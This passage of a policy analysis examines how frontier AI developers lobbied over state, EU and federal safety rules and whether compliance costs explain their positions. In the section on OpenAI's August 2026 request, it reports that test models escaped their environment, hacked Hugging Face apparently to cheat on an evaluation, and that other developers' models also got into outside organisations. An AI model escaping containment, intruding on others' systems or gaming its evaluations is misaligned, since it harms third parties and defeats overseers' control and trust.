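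The model assumes that customers impose a minimum, without data on how often they do. It also doesn't compare large and small sellers. But if such demands are common, they restore the burden that the exemption removed, because producing the documents costs a start-up about as much as it costs a leader.

This advantage gives a leader a reason to defend the law only if customers would stop asking for the documents after repeal. If banks wrote the requirements into their standard contracts, the start-up would keep paying to meet them after the law was gone. That part of the burden on rivals wouldn't count towards G, the yearly gain that a company would lose through repeal.

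### Large rivals with smaller safety teams

The claim that frontier AI rules cost rivals more holds best for large developers that have invested less in safety, and xAI and Meta are the usual examples. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *AI Safety Index*, which found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. On a second scorecard, which covers voluntary commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, Anthropic got a B– and the other leading laboratories got a C or worse. Both scorecards come from groups that campaign on AI safety, and xAI and Meta may have improved since.

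Suppose a leading developer already does nine tenths of the required work voluntarily and its rival does none of it. If the work costs $20 million in total, the rules add $2 million to the leader's costs and $20 million to the rival's. The Future Society's estimate leaves out a similar difference, because it assumes that every company already has a team that attacks its own models to find weaknesses. A company without such a team would also have to pay for one.

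But these rivals are rich. Meta takes in roughly $20 million of revenue every hour, so it won't leave the market over such a sum, and a fixed cost gives it no reason to raise its prices. The leader could gain more if the law slowed a rival down. The Future Society allows for a little over five months of extra internal evaluation for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If a rival could start that work only after training, it might release its model almost half a year late, a long delay in this market.

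The state laws are unlikely to cause such a delay. A developer must publish its report by the day of release, with no waiting period, and it can test early versions while training continues. It also writes its own framework and can make it undemanding, though a strict regulator could still cause trouble for a company that does. New York's new office might become such a regulator, but it made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

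Part of any extra burden also results from the rival's own choices. Meta declined to sign Europe's Code of Practice, saying that Europe was on the wrong path. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, companies outside the Code may find it more expensive to comply with the law. If Meta does face higher costs for this reason, it can remove its competitors' advantage by signing.

### Open-weight developers

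Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor how people use it, correct a fault in every copy or withdraw it. The American laws require very little monitoring, correction or withdrawal. New York's definition of deployment includes giving others a model to copy or modify, so the developer must provide a report when it releases the weights. The security section of the developer's framework covers only unreleased weights. The developer must also report incidents it learns about, but it will probably learn of fewer than a company that runs its model on its own servers.

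European law is harder on open-weight developers. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance guide, explains that open-source models are partly exempt from the basic documentation duties but lose the exemption if they carry systemic risk. The developer must then mitigate that risk but can't do it by blocking suspicious users. It has to make the model safe enough before release, for example by removing dangerous knowledge, or keep the weights private. For a company whose product is a downloadable model, keeping the weights private could cost far more than the paperwork.

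Future rules could widen the difference. According to Spangler, Governor Hochul said in September that New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". A developer that runs every copy of its model can switch them all off, but an open-weight developer can switch off only the copies it runs itself, so a duty to stop every copy would amount to a ban on releasing weights. Developers of closed models would gain much more from defending such a rule than from defending today's reporting duties. OpenAI says it doesn't want that outcome. Lehane warns against letting frontier safety policy become a policy on open weights, and argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response instead of at the frontier.

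Many of the best-known open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, wherever the company is based. In practice, there are two large gaps in how the laws apply to Chinese developers.

The three state laws apply only above a computing threshold, so a company that gets close to the frontier with little computing has no obligations under them. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, reportedly cost about $6 million, though CSIS thinks the full cost of developing it was much higher. Michigan legislators have proposed a different test, which would cover a developer that spends more than $5 million on one model and more than $100 million on all its models in a year. That would bring in cheaper models, but also start-ups with large computing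 bills and no sales. For a company that only just met the test, $20 million would be a fifth of its computing budget.

The other gap is enforcement. A state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or assets in the United States. American cloud companies can host such a company's model without becoming frontier developers, so a customer in New York could use a model for which nobody had published a safety framework. This is the least favourable case in the theory for a leading American developer, because it pays to comply while a competitor with lower prices does not. The EU is better placed because its AI Office can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

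### What happened under European privacy law

The best evidence that regulation can favour large technology companies comes from the GDPR. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

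By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The shift also depended on the GDPR's liability rules. A website can be liable for what its vendors do with visitors' data, so it has a reason to drop a vendor it doesn't know well. The American state laws on frontier AI put no such responsibility on a developer's customers.

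Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from twelve months before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less, and its share rose in advertising and analytics. Websites that the law didn't cover also cut back on vendors. This finding applies to AI better than the change in Google's share does, because these customers applied a legal standard where no law required them to, as a bank would if it demanded a safety framework from an exempt start-up.

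The largest estimates come from mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers' benefit and total app use both fell by about a third in the long run.

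That study relies heavily on timing to link the exit of apps to the GDPR, and other changes in the store during those years could account for part of it. The study is also weak evidence about frontier AI. The GDPR had no general exemption for small developers, and a hobbyist with a free app may give up over a few days of legal work. A company spending hundreds of millions on a model won't abandon it over such a small expense. The study is a better guide to what could happen if legislators extended frontier duties to the many small firms that adapt existing models.

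*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much of the wage bill at American workplaces went on complying with regulation of every kind. It combines data on the occupations at these workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. The share averaged 1.34%, and was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at both smaller and larger ones.

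That pattern is consistent with exemptions protecting the smallest firms and the largest firms spreading their costs over more staff. It suggests that the burden is heaviest for medium-sized developers just above a threshold. However, the study counts only wages, and its data end well before any regulation of AI models. An AI company with 500 employees may also have far more revenue than most firms of that size.

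### Making the rules easier on entrants

Legislators can reduce the burden on growing companies without weakening the duties on leaders. They could add duties in stages as revenue rises, with the audit last, instead of imposing them all at one revenue figure. The EU's wider AI rules do something similar. According to the European Commission, they extend simplified compliance, such as shorter technical documentation, from small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones, so that a company doesn't lose every concession as soon as it grows.

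Fees can work the same way. New York charges large developers "pro rata" for the cost of its new office, but the act doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. California's justice department expected its own work to cost $2 million a year. If New York's office costs the same, five companies paying equal shares would owe $400,000 each, which is 0.08% of revenue for a company at the threshold. If shares were based on revenue, the same company would owe perhaps a few thousand dollars, and the difference would be negligible for the leaders.

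Government testing could replace some of what an entrant would otherwise buy. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. All five are large or well funded. Offering smaller developers the same service for free would save them the cost of an outside evaluation, which The Future Society put at €101,000 to €410,000 per model. It would also give them access to expertise on weapons and cyberattacks that they would struggle to hire.

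Shared standards save money when developers can use the same work to meet several requirements. New York's office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard if the developer sends it a copy of each report. Europe's Code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, which should help companies behind the leaders. Software could lower the cost further. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that manual checks will become impractical and that developers will have to automate them. If independent firms sell compliance software to everyone, a newcomer will need less time and money to build the compliance systems the leaders already have.

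SB 53 also tries to lower the larger barrier by setting up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The state expected the planning to cost about $2.5 million, roughly a thousandth of The Future Society's figure for a single frontier model.

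## What have frontier developers done when safety rules were proposed, passed or attacked?

Frontier developers have mostly taken public positions on rules that legislatures were still debating. Anthropic has supported more of these rules than its competitors have. OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 in 2025, endorsed it in 2026 and then asked the state to make it stricter. Google and Meta have mostly argued for lighter rules, and xAI's record is mixed. No developer appears to have put much effort into defending a frontier safety law already in force, though those laws have so far faced only threats and draft proposals.

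### Licensing, and then SB 1047

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and suggested exempting small companies. Licensing would have been a higher barrier to entry than anything American legislatures have enacted since, but asking for it did not commit OpenAI to anything, because there was no bill. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were lobbying in Brussels to soften the parts of the EU AI Act that would apply to their models. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that a duty to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

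In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should set such rules. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, mainly by removing most of the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain. Many people took the letter for an endorsement, though Anthropic hadn't quite endorsed the bill.

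Elon Musk backed the bill. His company xAI was about a year old and had not yet published a safety framework, so it had more work to do to comply than the companies fighting the bill. Musk had been warning about AI for a decade, so conviction is the simplest explanation, although a law that slowed OpenAI down would also have suited xAI.

### SB 53 and the European code

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. In an August letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI had asked that developers following certain federal or international frameworks count as complying with California's rules. OpenAI (2025) published the letter with a warning about the 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures, and asked readers to imagine the Space Race if each state had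 set its own rules on transistors.

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quotes Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, as suspecting that the company's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down" rather than to harmonize rules. He also noted that OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for the federal regulation it said it preferred.

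In the letter, OpenAI also told Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Critics now make the same argument against OpenAI, and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the passage alongside the company's later requests. So OpenAI knew by 2025 that safety rules could burden smaller rivals more, and it gave this as a reason against them.

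Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction only after the legislature had passed it. Trade associations whose members included Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lobbied against New York's 2025 bill, the RAISE Act. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, also criticised it, so even the company friendliest to regulation was selective about which bills it supported.

Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose models came out in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and OpenAI (2026) describes itself as the first American company to do so. Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the testing duties, and objected to the copyright provisions. Signing alone is weak evidence of what a company wanted, but xAI's choice is more informative because it had a less developed safety program than the leaders and still accepted the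 safety chapter.

OpenAI announced that it would sign the European code about a month before it wrote to Newsom. It could then offer its work under the code as a substitute for complying with California's bill. Spending to meet one set of rules can therefore give a company a reason to resist another, which complicates the idea that such spending turns companies into defenders of regulation.

### Massachusetts divides the leading companies

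On 24 July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill containing the most demanding test of these positions so far. It would require outside organisations to evaluate the leading developers' models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days and publish their findings. Massachusetts would have a compliance audit similar to the yearly one in Illinois, but its evaluators would also judge how dangerous a model is without relying on the developer's guidelines (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

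Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI objected, warning that frequent reviews would slow the release of models that could help defend against cyberattacks. It wanted other states to copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. Google sided with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying legislators over the final text, according to *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

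One evaluation every 120 days is about three a year. At €410,000 each, the top of The Future Society's range for an outside evaluation, that comes to roughly €1.2 million per model, which is too little to explain why the companies disagree. Delay is a more serious worry. But the state could not use the findings to stop a company developing AI, so a delay would have to come from the work of helping the evaluators, or from a company's reluctance to release a model that the evaluators had just criticised in public.

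Raising rivals' costs also doesn't explain Anthropic's support very well, because the duty would fall on Anthropic as well as on OpenAI and Google, which can easily afford it. Anthropic may think the evaluations would make a catastrophe less likely. It may also expect its models to do well in them. Public findings let customers compare developers, so the company with the best results would benefit even if the evaluations cost very little.

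### What OpenAI's September statement changed

OpenAI's position on the Massachusetts bill shifted less on 9 September than it appeared to. In a post that day, Lehane listed "independent audits in the frontier safety legislation under consideration in Massachusetts" among the measures that the company had supported. The bill contains both a yearly compliance review and the 120-day evaluations, but Lehane did not mention the evaluations, and OpenAI already supported yearly audits in Illinois. Lehane also wrote that the company would prefer the federal government to require independent technical assessments, which is close to what it had been telling Massachusetts all along.

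OpenAI's tone did change between July and September. In July, Lehane (2026) had warned states in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* against "policy creep" beyond the elements they already shared, and against conducting highly technical reviews that federal experts would do better. The September post said that aligning state laws did not mean freezing their requirements, and that OpenAI would back serious proposals even if it would have designed them differently. A legislator could quote those lines in favour of the whole Massachusetts bill. But OpenAI had not explicitly withdrawn its objection to the evaluations, and a final bill with the yearly audit but not the evaluations would give the company roughly what it had asked for.

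That could still happen, or the provisions could disappear. The House passed its version of the bill 148 to 2 without any rules on frontier AI (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree on a text since 30 July. If they don't agree by 5 January, the bill dies with the session.

### OpenAI endorses the laws it had resisted

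OpenAI's position changed more than any other developer's after the state laws passed. In its policy agenda of 3 June 2026, it supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as frameworks that other states should follow. By July it was describing them as a common baseline. OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can then adopt.

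In the June agenda, OpenAI also says it supports overriding state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. The company is therefore defending the content of the three laws, at least for now, but not the states' right to keep them. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also helped fund a political group that wants federal law to override the states.

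Supporting state laws may also have carried little political risk for OpenAI. The Trump administration had threatened states that passed AI rules it opposed, but in May, Semafor reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the White House had approved OpenAI's pursuit of state regulation.

On 21 August OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to seek changes to that law. In July two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. California's reporting rules didn't cover the incident, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

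OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor models for this kind of behaviour during training and evaluation, and to require stronger security throughout development. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's narrow definition of the behaviour, which covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI made the request ten days before the legislature's session ended, which left very little time to act on it in 2026.

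This episode fits the economic argument better than any other in the record. OpenAI had been building such monitoring for its own models, and said that its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had therefore already paid much of K, the one-off cost of the machinery. It also intended to keep monitoring whether or not the law required it, so a legal duty would add little to r, its recurring cost. A competitor that had built nothing would have to pay both costs in full.

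Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request could create a regulatory "moat" against start-ups. But start-ups would face the new costs only if legislators narrowed their exemption. Google, xAI, Meta and Anthropic are the companies most likely to pay. Meta and Anthropic disclosed escapes of their own within days of OpenAI's, and Anthropic's Claude models had got into three outside organisations, so both companies had good reason to build similar systems without a law.

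OpenAI had other reasons to ask. It had just suffered an embarrassing accident and needed to show regulators and investors that it took the problem seriously. Another escape at any company could lead to much harsher rules for all of them. Kimura acknowledged that the safeguards might be necessary as well as useful to OpenAI.

### Four more California bills

The September post also endorsed four bills on their way to Newsom's desk. All four became law.

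| Bill | What it does | Who bears most of the cost | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up a voluntary system of approved organisations that assess AI models | The assessors, and developers that choose to use them | 9 September 2026 |
| AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence | Auditors | 9 September 2026 |
| SB 1119 | Requires risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and default time limits for children who use companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI | 10 September 2026 |
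| AB 1864 | Makes gene-synthesis companies follow safety guidelines and verify their customers | Gene-synthesis companies | 30 September 2026 |

The timing makes these endorsements weak evidence of effort. The legislature had already passed all four bills, and CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the Wednesday OpenAI's post appeared. The post may have encouraged the governor, but it can't have won any votes in the legislature. Most of the costs also fall on other people. California State Senate material describes SB 813's framework as voluntary, and AB 1864 regulates a different industry. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents AB 1864 as a way to keep powerful biological tools out of the wrong hands.

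SB 1119 does bind OpenAI. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. By default, the law limits a child to two hours a day with a companion chatbot, which directly reduces use of the product. OpenAI had told Newsom on 28 August that it supported the bill, in a letter titled *Senate Bill 1119* (2026). The company would have found it very hard to oppose the bill in public, whatever it thought of the costs.

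Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four, but he didn't say which. He attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. The post was less open about SB 53, saying that OpenAI "has supported" the law but omitting the August 2025 letter.

### The moratorium, the executive order and the Colorado suit

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state laws. Google and Meta also wanted federal law to override state laws, and Google wanted a light federal framework as well. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* that it was too blunt and asked Congress for a national transparency standard. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from a budget bill. Republican governors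 and attorneys general from both parties had also campaigned against it, so Anthropic deserves little of the credit for its defeat.

No state had a frontier safety law in force during that fight, and California didn't enact SB 53 until September. Anthropic was defending the chance to have such laws. Its beliefs, or its commercial reputation for caution, explain this better than a wish to protect compliance spending, since it had not yet had to pay for compliance.

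President Trump tried a different approach in December 2025, signing an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones and refer them to a new litigation task force at the Justice Department. SB 53 was due to take effect three weeks later, but the only state law the order named was Colorado's.

Colorado's AI law concerns discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It requires developers and users of AI to disclose information about systems that help decide matters such as who gets a mortgage or a job. xAI sued to block the law in spring 2026, arguing that it was unconstitutional. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* reports that the Justice Department then moved to join the suit, its first intervention in a case against a state's AI rules. It objected especially to an exception for algorithms meant to increase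 diversity or redress past discrimination.

The suit shows how a developer and the federal government could attack a state law together. It is weak evidence of xAI's view of testing and reporting rules, because the company had accepted the safety chapter of the European code. No developer is known to have brought a similar case against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Such a case would force the other companies to decide whether to help the state defend its law.

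### The testing order of May 2026

The White House nearly adopted a testing scheme in May 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company kept it from general release. Officials drafted an order that would have let developers voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. They stated explicitly in the draft that it created no licensing requirement. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that officials spent weeks negotiating the text and briefed the leading companies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support.

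Trump called off the signing on Thursday 21 May, while technology executives were on their way to Washington to attend it. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Press accounts agree that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, called the president that morning. Officials had thought Sacks accepted the order. According to Politico, Sacks told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licence in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The *Washington Post* reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also called to argue against signing. Semafor's sources named the same three men and said they had found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff.

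Musk called the report false and said that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign", in a post quoted in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg had spoken to the president only afterwards. The claims come from anonymous sources and the denials from interested parties, so the question remains open for both men, but there is little doubt about Sacks.

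Trump signed a narrower order in June. In mid-July, according to Lehane, the administration was still working out standards and timelines for testing models' cyber capabilities and aimed to finish by early August. It was already testing models.

Anthropic and OpenAI had little to gain from raising rivals' costs here, because companies could have stayed out of the scheme. They would gain only if it later became compulsory, as Sacks feared. Anthropic had a more immediate reason to want a settled procedure. The White House had stopped it from giving more companies access to Mythos, while OpenAI was expanding access to GPT-5.5, a model nearly as capable, with much less scrutiny. Even so, the industry wanted the scheme to be less burdensome. Pigman cites reports that technology companies pressed for a 14-day window instead of 90 days.

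### The record by company

A dash means that the company took no clear public position.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk in favour |
| Blocking state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed | In favour | In favour, with a light federal framework | In favour | – |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed safety chapter only |
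| SB 53 before passage, 2025 | Endorsed | Opposed | – | Mild praise once passed | – |
| Federal testing order, May 2026 | In favour | In favour | – | Zuckerberg reportedly against; Meta disputes this | Musk reportedly against; Musk denies it |
| Massachusetts evaluations, 2026 | In favour | Opposed; later backed "independent audits" | Reportedly opposed | – | – |
| SB 53 after passage, 2026 | In favour | In favour, and wants it stricter until federal law replaces it | – | – | – |

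### Does compliance spending explain these positions?

A wish to raise rivals' costs explains developers' positions only in part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did much of the work that SB 53 requires, so it should have cost them similar amounts. Yet Anthropic endorsed it, OpenAI opposed it and Google took no clear position. Musk supported the strictest bill when xAI had done the least safety work. Meta's refusal to sign the European code fits that explanation better, since Meta was behind the leaders on safety testing, but xAI was also behind and signed the code's safety chapter.

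OpenAI probably reversed its position on SB 53 for some reason other than having built its machinery. The reversal resembles the switch that the economics predicts once a company has built it, but OpenAI had most of it before the law passed. If K was that small, only a narrow range of gains from the rule would have made the company switch, and OpenAI's gain is unlikely to have fallen within that range.

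Several developments within a few months of each other could explain the June endorsement or the August request. California, New York and Illinois had passed similar laws or were about to, which made a single standard based on them look achievable. The White House had reportedly stopped objecting. Mythos had shown what the new models could do. The Hugging Face hack happened in July, too late to explain the endorsement, but it very likely explains the request.

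OpenAI attributes its September endorsements to a rise in perceived danger, and the dates support that explanation. But it doesn't explain why companies acted differently. Meta also disclosed that its models had escaped, yet it didn't join OpenAI in asking California for a stricter law.

Anthropic is the developer whose conduct best fits a sincere belief in safety rules. It has favoured stricter rules in most of these disputes, including the Massachusetts dispute, where its own costs would rise as much as anyone's. But it also asked legislators to weaken SB 1047 and criticised the RAISE Act. Because a reputation for safety also helps it sell to cautious businesses, we can't tell from its conduct whether it acts from belief or self-interest.

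Political ties seem to have influenced the outcome more than they influenced what the companies wanted. OpenAI had good enough relations with the White House to get its approval for state laws, yet it supported a testing order that some of Trump's other allies disliked. Two of the leading developers had spoken in favor of the order, but it failed because Sacks could reach the president on the morning of the signing.

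Five companies and seven measures are too few to separate these explanations statistically. Compliance spending is more useful for predicting which version of a rule a company will accept. OpenAI wanted the audit it had already agreed to in Illinois instead of the Massachusetts evaluations, and in California it asked for the kind of monitoring it had just built.

### Has any developer fought for a law already in force?

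Anthropic's opposition to the 2025 moratorium took effort and put the company at odds with the administration, but there was no frontier safety law to save at the time. OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened when the law was already in force and nobody was trying to repeal it. The request was a LinkedIn post, and it did the company little harm beyond prompting some awkward questions about its earlier opposition. OpenAI has also enlarged its policy team, according to *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, September 2026), but a bigger team can lobby for or against safety rules.

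The preemption draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan has been the nearest thing to a repeal bill, and OpenAI did not resist it. Lehane's July post called the work "a productive step forward" and said that many of the provisions deserved support. OpenAI was willing to give up the state laws before it knew what would replace them. But in September it also backed a federal measure that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, so it wasn't asking Congress to replace the state laws with nothing.

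## Would they defend strong rules or only the ones they already meet?

Frontier developers are most likely to defend rules that they already roughly meet, and the federal proposals of 2026 mostly fit that expectation. OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a national law that would keep duties like those in California, New York and Illinois and stop states from adding to them. But both companies also asked for some duties that no state imposes, and in November Anthropic's chief executive asked for several that would slow Anthropic down.

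### Why a company might defend a rule and fight a stricter one

A company that has already built its compliance machinery keeps a rule if the gain from weaker competition exceeds the recurring cost. A stricter rule would make it build more machinery. Let g be the extra yearly gain from the stricter rule, k the yearly share of the extra building cost and s the extra recurring cost. The company supports the stricter rule only if

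g > k + s.

The incumbent from the earlier example pays 500 a year to comply with a rule worth 1,125 a year to it, so it defends the rule. A legislator then proposes an outside audit that would hold rivals back enough to earn the incumbent another 350 a year, but would cost it 300 a year to prepare for and 200 a year to undergo. The incumbent opposes the audit because the total cost of 500 exceeds the gain of 350. If the audit becomes law anyway and the incumbent prepares for it, repeal would save it only 200 a year and lose it the 350, so it defends the audit too.

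A company's opposition to a stricter rule is therefore a poor guide to what it will do once the rule is in force. In 2025, power companies still opposed a mercury standard that they had spent little on meeting, and they backed its repeal. But a company that already does the extra work may even ask for the stricter rule, as OpenAI did with monitoring in California, because its added cost of complying (k) is close to zero.

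Congress could copy the states' present duties into a federal ceiling, which would apply the duties nationwide and prevent states from adding to them. A company that wanted to protect its present position would have reason to ask for such a law. One that wanted stronger rules would ask for a federal floor, a ceiling well above current law, or an agency with the power to raise the standard.

### Three federal proposals

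OpenAI published its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their June discussion draft into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party. Anthropic had meanwhile been showing congressional offices its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) relayed Politico's story, which cited three people who knew of the effort.

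| | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or audits | A federal centre before public release; independent auditors yearly; certified assessors periodically | Independent auditors yearly; for the largest developers, licensed evaluators who report at least every six months | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay |
| Who licenses evaluators | The federal centre certifies the assessors | Commerce Department | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves |
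| Who can block a model | Nobody | Commerce Secretary | A federal court, on the Commerce Department's petition |
| On what proof | – | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary finding is enough for up to 45 days, then a full written one | Foreseeable and imminent risk, argued before a court that owes the department no deference |
| State law overridden | Laws on "the same frontier safety risks", once a federal framework exists | Duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents | Similar duties, plus state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
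| Can an agency update the standard? | Yes | Yes, but it can only raise the thresholds for coverage | No |

The FRONTIER Act is the strictest of the three on licensing and blocking, and no company wrote it. A "large" developer under the bill has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must have a safety framework, report incidents and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator judges whether the expected benefits of the developer's models outweigh their catastrophic risks, a judgment that an Illinois auditor does not make.

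These thresholds would change which companies the rules burden. A well-funded laboratory with modest sales, say $100 million over three years, is exempt from most of the state duties. The FRONTIER Act would count it as large if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development over the same period. The lower tier would cost some newcomers more than current law does, while only the leaders would face the licensed evaluations. A leader that wanted to raise rivals' costs would therefore support the audit and oppose the evaluations.

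None of the proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved eleven other AI-related bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. That month, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a bill that Semafor described as the only one with a chance before 2027.

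### OpenAI wants stricter rules from Washington

OpenAI's statements about stricter rules look contradictory. In July it warned states against "policy creep", and in September it wrote that aligning state laws did not mean freezing their requirements. The June blueprint suggests how the company reconciles these positions. It calls the three state laws a foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint", and gives the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the job of building on them.

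There is a good case for that division of labour. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no state has. If several states ran different tests on the same model, they would also repeat much of each other's work.

The blueprint would add to developers' obligations. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and equipment. Developers would also have to share measurements of recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of its successors), which certified assessors would check. OpenAI already voluntarily gives CAISI models to test, so its k for the evaluations is probably small. Sharing the measurements would be a bigger step because there is no agreed way to make them yet.

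But OpenAI's proposed evaluation could not stop a release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would decide. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving an overloaded CAISI a limited extension. But Khan also sees legitimate value in not letting a single government censor block a company's release. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, likes the choice of CAISI because he thinks mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is less likely to turn into a licensing regime.

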